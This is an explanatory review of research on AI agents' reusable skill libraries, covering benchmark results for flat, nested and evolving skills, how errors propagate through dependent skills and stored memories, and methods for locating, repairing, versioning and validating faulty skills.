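| Model and method | Tasks completed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no skills | 98% | 1.72 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stored skills | 90% | 0.34 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, throwaway scripts | 96% | 0.16 million |
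| GPT-5.2, no skills | 94% | 1.18 million |
| GPT-5.2, stored skills | 90% | 0.26 million |
| GPT-5.2, throwaway scripts | 85% | 0.06 million |

A script passes results from one tool to the next without sending them through the model, whether or not the script is stored as a skill. On these 48 tasks, stored skills also lowered the success rate of both models.

The same caution applies to SkillCraft's reuse figures. The average skill ran 3.2 to 4.8 times, depending on the model, but these counts don't measure reuse in other tasks, because a skill that processes five cocktails in one task counts as running five times.

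### From flat to nested skills

In the nested version, skills could call other skills up to ten layers deep.

| Model | Measure | No skills | Flat | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Average tokens | 1.23 million | 0.26 million | 0.60 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average tokens | 1.36 million | 0.40 million | 0.63 million |

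GPT-5.2 did worse with nested skills than with no skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed as many tasks with nested skills as with flat ones, but used over 50% more tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 also used more tokens with nesting, 0.68 million compared with 0.53 million.

The token averages cover only tasks that the agent completed in both of the modes being compared. They leave out any tokens the agent used trying to debug a nested skill before failing the task. The averages may therefore understate how many tokens nesting uses, especially for GPT-5.2, which failed more tasks in that mode.

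#### The dog-breed encyclopedia

Chen and colleagues trace one failure through three layers of skills. The agent had to write encyclopedia entries for several dog breeds, and it built these skills:

```
get_breed_profile(breed)            returns name, temperament, life span
analyze_breed_complete(breed)       calls get_breed_profile, then splits
                                    the temperament into separate words
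compile_breed_encyclopedia(breeds)  calls analyze_breed_complete for
                                    every breed
```

For some rare breeds, the data service has no temperament data, so get_breed_profile returns an empty value in that field. The next skill, analyze_breed_complete, splits the field as text and crashes on the empty value. The error stops compile_breed_encyclopedia, so the agent gets no encyclopedia, even though most breeds had complete data.

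The verifier's third stage wouldn't catch this fault. If one of a profile's five fields is empty, only 20% of the output is missing, well below the 50% limit. The empty value may even accurately reflect the service's data. The two skills are incompatible because one can return an empty value and the other can't accept it. A skill contract that listed which fields can be empty would have exposed the mismatch before any rare breed came up.

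A flat skill could make the same mistake, but the damage would probably be smaller. The agent would usually run a flat skill once for each breed, so a crash on one breed would leave the other entries intact. SkillCraft also instructs agents to process items directly if a skill fails two or three times. In the nested version, the top skill loops over the breeds, so missing data for one breed stops the whole encyclopedia. If each of five breeds independently has a 5% chance of missing data, this will happen 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time.

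Chen and colleagues give three reasons why nesting skills led to worse results. A skill can fail because of any skill it builds on, early skills can have faults that appear only on unusual inputs, and tracing an error through several layers can take more effort than doing the task with ordinary tool calls. They don't measure how much each reason contributes.

#### Successful runs and failed tasks

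Nested skills often had success rates of 95% to 99% per run, but this didn't lead to more completed tasks. A single failed run can be enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and runs ten skills in each. If 20 of the tasks each contain one failed run that the agent can't recover from, 980 of the 1,000 runs succeed (98%), but the agent completes at most 80 tasks.

A run can also count as successful and still cause the failure. When get_breed_profile returned an empty temperament, it finished without an error, so it would count as a success, even though the empty value caused a crash one layer higher.

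The run rates are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues report 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with flat skills over all tasks, but 98% to 100% when they break the same results down by difficulty. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so the two sets of figures must be defined differently or contain an error.

#### Would stricter checks help?

SkillCraft tests nested skills but checks them only weakly before adding them to the library, so its results can't show that well-tested hierarchies would fail too. SCAFFOLD's web agent did better with nested skills, but SCAFFOLD tested each new skill on a held-out run and fine-tuned its model. Neither project compared flat and nested libraries under both a weak and a strict check with everything else the same, which would be a direct test. SkillCraft also doesn't break down success by nesting depth, so it isn't clear whether problems start at two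 layers or at five.

*SkillLens* (2026), a later design, combines a hierarchy with a verifier that helps decide which parts of a skill to reuse. The paper acknowledges that noisy or badly structured initial skills can still cause unnecessary rewriting, and it doesn't study how the library grows over long periods. Headings that only help an agent find skills, like those Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested, don't spread faults, because grouping skills doesn't make them call one another.

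SkillCraft also can't show how newer models would perform. A model that is better at programming might handle the missing temperament when writing the skill, or find the fault quickly from the error message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already lost no tasks overall from nesting, while GPT-5.2 lost about 14, so the damage varies between models.

### Skills that transfer

SkillCraft's best evidence of reuse comes from a separate experiment in which agents used a fixed skill library from one set of tasks on another set in the same task families.

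| Model | Skills from | Used on | Success without skills | Success with skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 60 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 | −41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 55 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |

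Between 97% and 100% of these skill runs succeeded. But the tasks in a family are very similar, so success across them is only modest evidence that a skill generalizes. For example, one medium cocktail task covers a Margarita, a Mojito, an Old Fashioned and a Martini, and the hard version adds a Negroni and one more call for each drink.

Chen and colleagues also report large gains when agents applied skills learned on hard tasks to hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro went from 16 to 21 successes out of 21. In one place they say the agents learned the skills and applied them on different tasks, and in another they say the tasks were the same. The benchmark has only one hard task per family, so the agents must have repeated the tasks from which they had learned the skills, which isn't reuse by the definition used here.

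Skills can also move between models. In another experiment, Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models each wrote skills for eight hard tasks, and then all four models attempted the tasks with each set of skills. With Claude's skills, every model completed all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model that writes a skill matters more than the ability of the model that runs it. The token differences are better evidence for this conclusion than the success rates, because with only eight tasks, one success or failure changes a score by 12.5 percentage points.

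The transcripts also suggest that knowing when not to write a skill matters. On an easy task about three cat breeds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in nine ordinary calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a skill that left out two of the required fields, then ran it on all three breeds despite a warning each time. It completed the task after several repairs, but used about twice as many tokens as Claude.

### SkillFlow

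Errors can pass from one task to another even if no skill calls another. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revise a small library of skills after every task. A mistake in the library can affect the next attempt, and the record of that attempt then affects the next revision.

SkillFlow has 166 tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks resemble office work, such as updating financial workbooks, extracting data from scanned invoices and checking warehouse records. Tasks in a family follow the same workflow but involve different subjects. In one family, the agent calculates weighted risk scores in spreadsheets about hospitals, ports and cloud services. GPT-5.3-Codex drafted the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them, and people made the final checks.

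The agent works through each family in order of difficulty:

1. It attempts the first task without skills.
2. A checking program tests the result, and the model receives a description of what was missing or wrong.
3. The model reads this feedback and a record of the attempt, then writes a patch that can add, change or delete skill files.
4. The agent attempts the next task with the updated library, and the cycle repeats.

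SkillFlow starts with an empty library for each new task family. It has no separate admission check, so a patch takes effect even if the new skill is wrong. The agent revises a skill using feedback from the task it just attempted, and doesn't test the revision until the next task.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models in the agent programs that suited them best:

| Model | No skills | Evolving skills | Change in points | Skills per family | Tasks that used a skill |
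|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.65% | 71.08% | +8.43 | 1.05 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.31% | 34.94% | +6.63 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.40% | 55.42% | +6.02 | 2.55 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.13% | 36.75% | +3.62 | 1.05 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.43% | 60.84% | +2.41 | 1.50 | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.42% | 56.02% | +0.60 | 1.50 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.63% | 56.63% | 0.00 | 2.55 | 53% |
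| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.35% | 36.75% | −0.60 | 4.60 | 51% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.18% | 44.58% | −0.60 | 5.45 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.70% | 24.10% | −0.60 | 5.20 | 67% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.41% | 46.39% | −6.02 | 1.10 | 85% |

The average change was a gain of 1.8 points. Using skills often did not guarantee improvement. GPT-5.3 Codex used them most often and lost 10 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 used them in fewer than half its tasks and gained 14. Newer models did not always gain more either. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved, but their successors, M2.7 and Sonnet 4.6, did not.

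The comparison doesn't isolate the value of storing skills, because the agents without skills received no feedback from earlier tasks. Zhao and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 its full history of earlier attempts instead of skills, and it scored lower than it did with neither. They report that score as 51.04% in one place and 47.41% in another, and neither corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 166. A long history can distract a model, so a short summary of the feedback might still have worked as well as a skill.

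#### How wrong skills persist

Each update depends on three things:

new library = patch(old library, record of the latest attempt, feedback)

An error in an early skill can go unnoticed until the agent meets a task where it matters. Suppose an agent learns a skill called read_invoice from three tasks that all use euros, and the skill assumes that every invoice is in euros. All three tasks succeed, so the agent has no reason to change the skill until it fails on a fourth task with an invoice in dollars. The model could then repair the skill by having it read the currency from the page. If it instead wrote a separate skill for American suppliers, the original fault would remain, and the agent would fail again on an invoice in Swiss francs.

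Zhao and colleagues found that once a wrong skill had entered the library, the model often reused the flawed approach in later tasks. They suggest that a model has trouble escaping its own reasoning. SkillFlow's instructions to prefer small edits to broad rewrites may add to the problem. They prevent unnecessary changes to good skills, but may also keep the model from fixing bad ones.

Some models responded to new tasks by adding skills instead of improving old ones. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five skills per family but used a stored skill in only 12% of tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex combined most of what it learned into one skill per family, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but its performance still fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models differ more in their ability to recognise and repair a bad skill than in their ability to write one. This fits the results, but they support it with examples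 from the agents' records rather than a count of faulty skills and successful repairs.

#### A repair with a fault of its own

One example is a spreadsheet skill. The Python library openpyxl can write a formula into an Excel file but doesn't calculate the result, so a program that checks the result finds an empty cell. On a task about hospital beds, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to add the results by editing the file directly and accidentally erased some formulas. It detected the damage, started again from the original workbook and finished with results for all 167 formulas.

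The model then added the lesson to its skill. The new version explains the problem, recommends writing all the results in a single pass, and includes a script that does this. An agent that reads these instructions can avoid several failed attempts.

But the script's documentation wrongly lists lookups, arithmetic and statistics among the formulas the script can handle, when the code handles only formulas that copy another cell. An agent that trusted the documentation would leave most of the results in a similar workbook empty. The skill also has the agent run a separate program that checks for missing results, which should reveal the fault. Without that check, a sensible repair could have passed a new error to later tasks.

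The feedback can be wrong too. In two of the three failures that Zhao and colleagues show in detail, the checking program crashed because it used an option that another program didn't support. Such a crash doesn't show whether the agent's formulas were correct, but the model may still revise its skill in response.

### How much could be chance?

Neither SkillCraft nor SkillFlow reports repeated runs of its main comparisons, so luck could explain some of the differences. SkillCraft set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, to zero, but an agent's results can still vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and scores for a single setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature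 zero. Small early differences between runs often led to completely different solutions.

Smaller benchmarks give noisier scores. If SkillCraft's tasks are about as unpredictable as those coding tasks, the standard deviation for 126 tasks would be

1.5 × √(500/126) ≈ 3.0 points.

The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or about 4.2 points. For SkillFlow's 166 tasks, the same calculation gives 3.7 points.

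| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no skills to flat skills | +4.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2, flat to nested skills | about −11 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SkillFlow | +8.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, SkillFlow | −6.0 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, SkillFlow | +0.6 | 3.7 |

Only the second and third differences are more than twice their standard deviation. The drop from nesting is therefore probably real for GPT-5.2, but one model is weak evidence for a general rule about depth. The gain for Claude Opus 4.6 is less impressive because it is the largest of 11 results. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of 11 models would move that far in either direction by luck. Each change of 0.60 points is a single task, so it provides no evidence of gain or loss.

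These estimates are probably too small for SkillFlow. One unlucky attempt at the start of a family can produce a bad skill that affects the next seven or eight tasks, so their results are correlated. A better experiment would run each family several times, starting each time with an empty library.

A significance test on the published scores wouldn't solve the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single scores from two identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of cases. Scores on individual tasks can vary even more than averages. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, from the same starting conditions.

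The net change also doesn't show which tasks changed. Claude Opus 4.6's gain of 14 tasks could mean 14 new successes, or 30 new successes and 16 new failures. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted new successes and new failures separately in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks. They found that the best skills beat the others mainly by causing fewer failures on tasks the agent could already do, not by helping it solve more new ones. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent misread the situation or didn't check the result, whereas the skills mostly described procedures.

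### Copied errors in stored experience

An agent can also copy errors from records of past tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, another plans the path of a car, and the third identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, each agent retrieves records of similar tasks and uses them as examples. These records are episodic memories, not skills, but they allow a cleaner test of what happens when an agent learns from its own mistakes.

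The researchers gave every agent the same initial records and compared four rules for adding new ones:

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add attempts that match the known answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

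Saving every attempt was worse than saving nothing. A strict filter worked best in all three cases, but it relied on known correct answers, which an agent rarely has in practice. Filtering by the language model's judgement helped a lot with health records, but on driving the agent did worse with this filter than when it saved nothing new.

The researchers attribute this to what they call experience-following, the agent's tendency to produce an output similar to a stored one when the new task closely resembles the stored task. This helps if the stored output is right, but if it is wrong, the agent may copy the mistake and save the result as another example.

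A simple model shows how the feedback works. Let q be the share of stored records that are wrong, and suppose a new attempt is wrong with probability

w = 0.1 + 0.6q.

As an invented example, suppose an agent's error rate is w = 0.1 + 0.6q, where q is the share of its stored records that are wrong. With perfect records, the agent would make mistakes 10% of the time. If it saves every attempt, new records eventually outnumber the old ones, and q approaches w. The two are equal when q = 0.1 + 0.6q, which gives q = 25%. If a filter keeps all correct attempts but removes 80% of wrong ones, q settles at about 2.5%, and the agent makes mistakes about 12% of the time. A filter can therefore reduce errors in future attempts as well as in the stored records.

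Xiong and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the driving agent retrieve the same examples, but with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. The agent did better immediately, which suggests that errors in the examples were causing some of its mistakes. The gap between using corrected paths and using its own records widened over time when the agent saved every attempt or relied on the language model's judgement. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and the agent eventually did slightly better with its own records. In another test, they added random errors to the initial records. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even when the agent saved nothing new.

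The effect of a faulty skill may depend on whether it is stored as an example or as a function. A model can ignore a bad example or copy only part of it, while a faulty function repeats its error exactly. But a shared function only has to be corrected once, whereas an error copied into 50 records has to be removed from each of them.

Deleting bad records helped only when the agent could identify them reliably. The researchers removed a record if the agent had used it at least five times with poor results on average. When they judged the results against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged them, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, and the success rate on driving fell from 37.0% to 34.0%. The judge sometimes mistook good results for bad ones, so the agent lost records that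 had helped it.

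## How can a faulty skill be found and repaired once others depend on it?

Correcting a skill also affects the skills that depend on it, and can break any that work only because of the fault. A repair therefore has to cover the faulty skill and its dependants together. The dog-breed encyclopedia crashed, which made its fault visible, but a wrong number can pass through several layers without an error message.

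### One repair from start to finish

Suppose Kestrel, another invented supplier, writes 1240 euros as "1.240,00". The number tool that read_invoice uses deletes commas and treats the point as the decimal mark, so read_invoice returns 1.24. match_invoice checks only that an invoice doesn't exceed the value of its order, and 1.24 is far below that. monthly_report adds up the amounts without crashing, and the March total comes out 1,238.76 euros too low.

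Two more skills depend on the result. pay_invoice uses the order number from match_invoice but doesn't call that skill. supplier_statement, which lists what the company owes one supplier, calls read_invoice directly. The agent that wrote supplier_statement noticed that Kestrel's amounts were a thousand times too small, so it added a line that multiplies them by 1,000. This workaround gives the right amount for any Kestrel invoice from 1,000 to 999,999.99 euros.

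#### Locating the fault

An accountant notices that the March total disagrees with the ledger. The agent runs the report again and records what each skill receives and returns:

| Skill | Receives | Returns | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_invoice | "Total due: EUR 1.240,00" | 1.24 | 1,240.00 |
| match_invoice | 1.24 | Order 5512, amount accepted | Amount rejected |
| monthly_report | All matched invoices | 18,401.24 | 19,640.00 |

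read_invoice is the first skill to turn a correct input into a wrong output, so the repair belongs there. Adding the missing money in monthly_report would leave the other skills that depend on read_invoice with the wrong amount. Separately, match_invoice should also reject amounts far below the order's value.

*SkillNEO* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent audits the software packages a program uses. In a failed run, the agent included packages needed only for development and reported 22 findings instead of three. The first revision had the agent remove duplicates and compare the report with the scan. The report then matched the scan, but the scan still covered the wrong packages. The next revision changed the scanning instructions instead.

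Faults in written instructions are harder to locate, because there may be no intermediate values to compare. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method for finding suspicious actions in an agent's runs and tracing them to the text the agent consulted when it acted.

#### Finding the dependants

A search for skills that call read_invoice finds match_invoice and supplier_statement, and a search for their callers finds monthly_report. Both searches miss pay_invoice, which uses a value that came from read_invoice but doesn't call any of these skills. Finding it requires a log of where each skill's inputs came from.

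Faults in public skills are rarely easy to find and repair. *Skills Are Not Islands*, a study of 1.43 million public skills, reports that most dependencies are implicit and that a risky component can reach skills that never mention it. Software can infer missing links from documentation, but it doesn't find them all. In a library of 200 skills, *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) found no links for 59. The study had no human-checked list of links, so it couldn't measure how many real ones the method had missed. If a link is missing, a skill that depends on the faulty one may not be retested.

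The March report also needs correcting, since fixing the function doesn't change a document already sent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* notes that when an earlier result changes, the steps that used it may have to run again, and checks that passed may no longer be valid.

#### Fixing, retesting and rolling back

The agent writes version 2 of read_invoice and keeps version 1. The new version treats the last comma or point as the decimal mark if exactly two digits follow it. The agent then runs regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. It gives both versions the same saved invoices:

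| Skill | With version 1 | With version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoice | 1.24 (wrong) | 1,240.00 |
| match_invoice | Accepts 1.24 (wrong) | Accepts 1,240.00 |
| monthly_report | 18,401.24 (wrong) | 19,640.00 |
| pay_invoice | Order 5512 | Order 5512 |
| supplier_statement | 1,240.00 | 1,240,000.00 (wrong) |

The fix is correct, but it breaks supplier_statement, which still multiplies by 1,000. Rolling back to version 1 would repair the statement but make the monthly report wrong again. It is better to remove that workaround and release the two changes together. If either change fails its tests, the agent rolls back both.

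Shang, Ge and Guo (2026), in *GraphSkillAA*, automate a similar process for written skills connected in a graph. A model compares failed runs with related successes and proposes changes to particular fields or links. If the skill was right and the agent simply made a mistake, the system changes nothing. Otherwise it groups edits that depend on one another and retests each group on the examples that used the edited skill. It keeps a group only if

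errors fixed > successes broken + original failures still unresolved.

The system then tests all the surviving groups together. With GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing edits by diagnosis gave test accuracy 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than choosing random targets of the same type, so locating the fault seems to matter.

But the rule can accept a fix that makes some correct results wrong. The first invoice fix would pass (3 > 1) because it corrects three results, breaks one and leaves none unresolved. An accounts department might reasonably refuse any change that makes a correct statement wrong, however many other errors it fixes.

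Repairs are harder to contain when skills are stored in a model's weights. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that simple repairs made skills work better in combination but largely erased the skill being edited. Replacing one skill may also require retesting the skills trained alongside it.

### SkillOps

A skill contract makes these checks easier because it records what a skill's dependants can rely on. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, use a contract with five parts. For the repaired read_invoice, it might look like this:

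```
Precondition     the file opens and contains readable text
                 with a line labelled "Total due"
Operation        read_invoice, version 2
Typed output     supplier (text), date (YYYY-MM-DD),
                 amount (number), currency (three letters)
Validator        net amount + tax = total amount
Known failures   version 1 misreads decimal commas;
                 scanned images may contain no text
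```

Checking only the output type would not catch the original fault, because 1.24 is also a number. The validator would catch it on this invoice, where Kestrel lists a net amount of "1.000,00" and tax of "240,00". Version 1 reads these as 1 and 24,000, which don't add up to 1.24.

Many public skills leave out parts of such a contract. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that 28.9% didn't state when to use them, and that instructions for checking results and recovering from errors were underrepresented.

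SkillOps connects contracts with four kinds of link:

- Dependency: one skill's output supplies something another needs.
- Compatibility: the output has the type that the next skill expects.
- Redundancy: two skills have equivalent inputs and outputs.
- Alternative: two skills reach the same goal by different methods.

It uses these links to maintain the library. It can merge redundant skills, repair a skill, retire one that is obsolete or keeps failing, or add a missing validator. If two skills have a dependency link but no compatibility link, it can add an adapter, which here means code that converts one type into the other, not a set of weights. For example, the adapter could turn a date written as text into the separate year and month that match_invoice needs.

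SkillOps can also pass warnings along dependency links:

risk(s) = (1 − α) × own risk(s) + α × highest risk among the skills that s depends on.

Suppose α = 0.5, read_invoice has a risk of 0.8, and each skill above it has a risk of 0.1 of its own. The combined risk is then 0.45 for match_invoice and 0.275 for monthly_report. It falls with each layer, even though a wrong amount does just as much damage in monthly_report.

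#### What the experiments measured

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 ALFWorld tasks, using GPT-4o-mini for the other agents. A task counted as a success if the planned actions exactly matched an annotated sequence, so the test measured planning rather than completion of household tasks. SkillOps, using its own planner, scored 79.5%, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. In a separate test, a language-model planner that also received the correct task arguments scored the same 79.5%.

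A better test of maintenance is to compare how other agents perform with the same library before and after SkillOps has worked on it. Across seven agents, the gains ranged from zero to 2.9 points and averaged about 1.3. Agents that relied on simple retrieval tended to benefit more than those that planned with a language model.

Song and colleagues also removed parts of the full system:

| Part removed | Success with 200 skills |
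|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Risk passed along links | 79.0% |
| Retirement | 73.2% |
| Merging | 71.9% |
| All library maintenance | 71.9% |
| Repair | 55.9% |
| Adding validators | 38.0% |
| Adding adapters | 13.2% |

Removing adapters alone did far more damage than removing all library maintenance. This makes sense only if the smaller removals also disabled something outside the maintenance step. SkillOps's planner adds validators and adapters and makes repairs during tasks, so the last three rows probably measure the planner's work too. Passing risk along links changed the result by about one task in 185.

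The repairs are limited. For the larger libraries, the researchers added deliberately damaged copies of real skills, and SkillOps repaired a skill by copying missing files from a duplicate. This takes almost no language-model calls, but it couldn't fix how read_invoice handles decimal commas unless another copy of the skill already handled them correctly.

### Skill-V

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, treat a stored skill as a claim that new evidence can refute. Each skill has a purpose, a written procedure, a version number and, once the system has written one, a rubric that a program can check against a record of the agent's actions. When the rubric and the outcome of the task disagree, the rubric may be wrong:

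| Rubric | Task | Likely problem | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Rubric too loose | It accepts 1.24, so add the check on net amount and tax |
| Fails | Succeeds | Rubric too strict | It requires "Total due", so also allow "Amount payable" |

A disagreement between the rubric and the outcome doesn't prove that this skill caused the result, because the outcome covers the whole task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore proposes a revision, and a program compares the old and new rubrics on stored runs. The new rubric must do no worse on three measures: how often it disagrees with the outcome, how many successful runs it rejects, and its average accuracy on successes and failures. If the revision changes a strict requirement, it must improve at least one measure. The revision must also preserve the skill's original purpose.

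In one case, the original rubric accepted a run that collected one object when the task required two, so the revision counted distinct objects. In another, the rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a loop and rejected a successful run, so the revision raised the limit to three. This second revision still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs, but it passed the test because a revision only has to be no worse than the previous version.

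This test applies a new rubric to old records without having the agent retry the tasks, so it can't show whether a change to the written procedure helps. Old records can also be misleading if the environment has changed.

Skill-V also limits when the agent can use a skill. It searches for skills by similarity, checks their stated conditions, and uses a language model to remove any that the model confidently judges unsuitable. The success rate on ALFWorld was 71.9% with similarity search alone, 89.1% with the condition check added, and 95.3% with both filters.

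#### Revision compared with growth

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the library changed, and compared different ways of updating it:

| Changes to the library | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| New skills only | 68.8% |
| New skills, and revisions after failures | 67.2% |
| New skills, and revisions after failures and successes | 95.3% |
| The same, without the test on stored runs | 75.0% |

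A library that only grew did slightly worse than one that never changed. The jump to 95.3% is surprisingly large for a system that accepted only ten revisions during training. Each version also had its own trained model, so part of the difference may come from changes in the weights. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

A cleaner comparison keeps the final model fixed. That model completed 78.6% of tasks without skills, 89.0% with the starting library and 95.3% with the final one. The last gain, 6.3 points, combines the effects of new and revised skills. It may also represent only a few tasks, since most of the ALFWorld scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 64, the size of the validation batch.

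Skill-V scored lower than Skill1 on ALFWorld (95.3% compared with 97.5%) but higher on WebShop (85.9% compared with 82.9%). Skill-V's ALFWorld library had only 205 entries, while Skill1 had filled its library with 5,000 skills. But Skill-V's library had grown from 55 entries, and Skill-V has no way to delete a skill. New skills also become available before they have a rubric, so an early fault can affect tasks before any test catches it.

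### Repair, merge, retire or pin

Version pinning lets a skill keep using an older version of another skill it depends on while other skills move to a newer one. In the invoice example, supplier_statement could stay on version 1 of read_invoice until someone removes its workaround.

| Action | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Locating the fault and retesting every dependant | Workarounds for the old fault, and inputs that no test covers |
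| Merge | Comparing the skills and redirecting their callers | Rare inputs on which the skills differ |
| Retire | Moving each dependant to a replacement | Unrecorded dependants, and rare tasks that still need the skill |
| Pin | Keeping several versions and updating dependants later | The known fault, which remains in every pinned dependant |

Repair usually takes the most work at first, especially for written skills, because a model must carry out the instructions in each test, and one run may not be typical. Testing code by running it on saved invoices takes much less work. Pinning is the fastest way to limit the damage, but the fault still has to be repaired later. If supplier_statement stays on version 1, a Kestrel invoice for "86,50" will still appear as 8,650,000 euros, because version 1 reads the amount as 8,650 and the workaround multiplies that by 1,000.

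Merging skills reduces the number of places to fix but gives the merged skill more dependants. Retiring a skill is safer if the system requires a replacement first. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes an image-generation system whose skill manager can retire a skill only if it names an active replacement.

Rollback and pinning both require more than keeping old files. Li points out that rollback needs an explicit record of which version replaced which. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), old versions stay on disk for inspection, but the agent loads only the newest version of each skill, so a dependant can't stay on an older version. *Skills Are Not Islands* recommends records like lockfiles, which programmers use to list the exact version of every component.

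Some systems make each change to a skill reversible. Zhou and colleagues describe Memento-Skills, which runs unit tests on a rewritten skill and can restore the previous version. When the system in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) reorganises code skills, it looks at the skills directly above and below the one that just ran. It treats every change as provisional until the change passes validation.

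### Wrong instructions and ignored instructions

A failed run doesn't show whether an instruction was wrong or the agent ignored a good one. If read_invoice were a page of instructions, the agent might have followed a bad rule, such as "delete all commas", or skipped a good one, such as "check which decimal mark the supplier uses". A bad rule needs correcting, while a skipped one may only need clearer wording.

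*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillPlumber to separate these cases. One model labels each instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant to the run, without seeing whether the task succeeded. Another model uses the labels and the test feedback to find the cause of the failure, revises the skill and predicts what the change will do. A new run then tests the revision. The cycle stops at the first success or after five revisions.

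The table shows how many of 207 tasks each method solved. SkillRevise is an earlier method that diagnoses failed runs without labelling each instruction.

| Model and harness | Initial skill | SkillRevise | SkillPlumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 90 | 124 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 90 | 128 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenHands | 71 | 105 | 134 |

Some of SkillPlumber's gain comes from extra attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks on its first attempt with the initial skill. When it ran that unchanged skill five more times, it solved 48 at least once, compared with 59 for SkillPlumber.

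Tan and colleagues then ran the final skills three more times on the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had originally failed. SkillPlumber's skills solved an average of 22 tasks per run, compared with 7.0 for the initial skills and 7.3 for SkillRevise's. This is good evidence that many of SkillPlumber's repairs didn't succeed just by luck. Labelling the instructions also seems to help, since SkillPlumber originally solved 24 of these tasks with the labels and 19 without them.

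But SkillPlumber revises and scores each skill on the same task. The paper states this and compares it to repairing a program against its own tests. The result shows that the system can repair a skill for a task it will face again, but not that the skill transfers to new tasks. For example, a skill revised on Kestrel's March invoice might still fail on the April one.

The only transfer test used the same tasks with different models. With skills that GPT-5.5 had revised, Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18, while each model solved 9 with its own initial skills. SkillPlumber also leaves scripts unchanged, so it could rewrite the instructions around a function like read_invoice but couldn't correct the function's code.

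### Who checks the validator?

Like a unit test, a validator can share a skill's mistakes if the same model wrote both. Suppose the validator for read_invoice uses the same faulty number tool, and Kestrel sends an invoice with a net amount of "10.000,00", tax of "2.400,00" and a total of "12.400,00". Version 1 reads these as 10, 2.4 and 12.4. The first two add up to the third, so the validator accepts an amount that is a thousand times too small.

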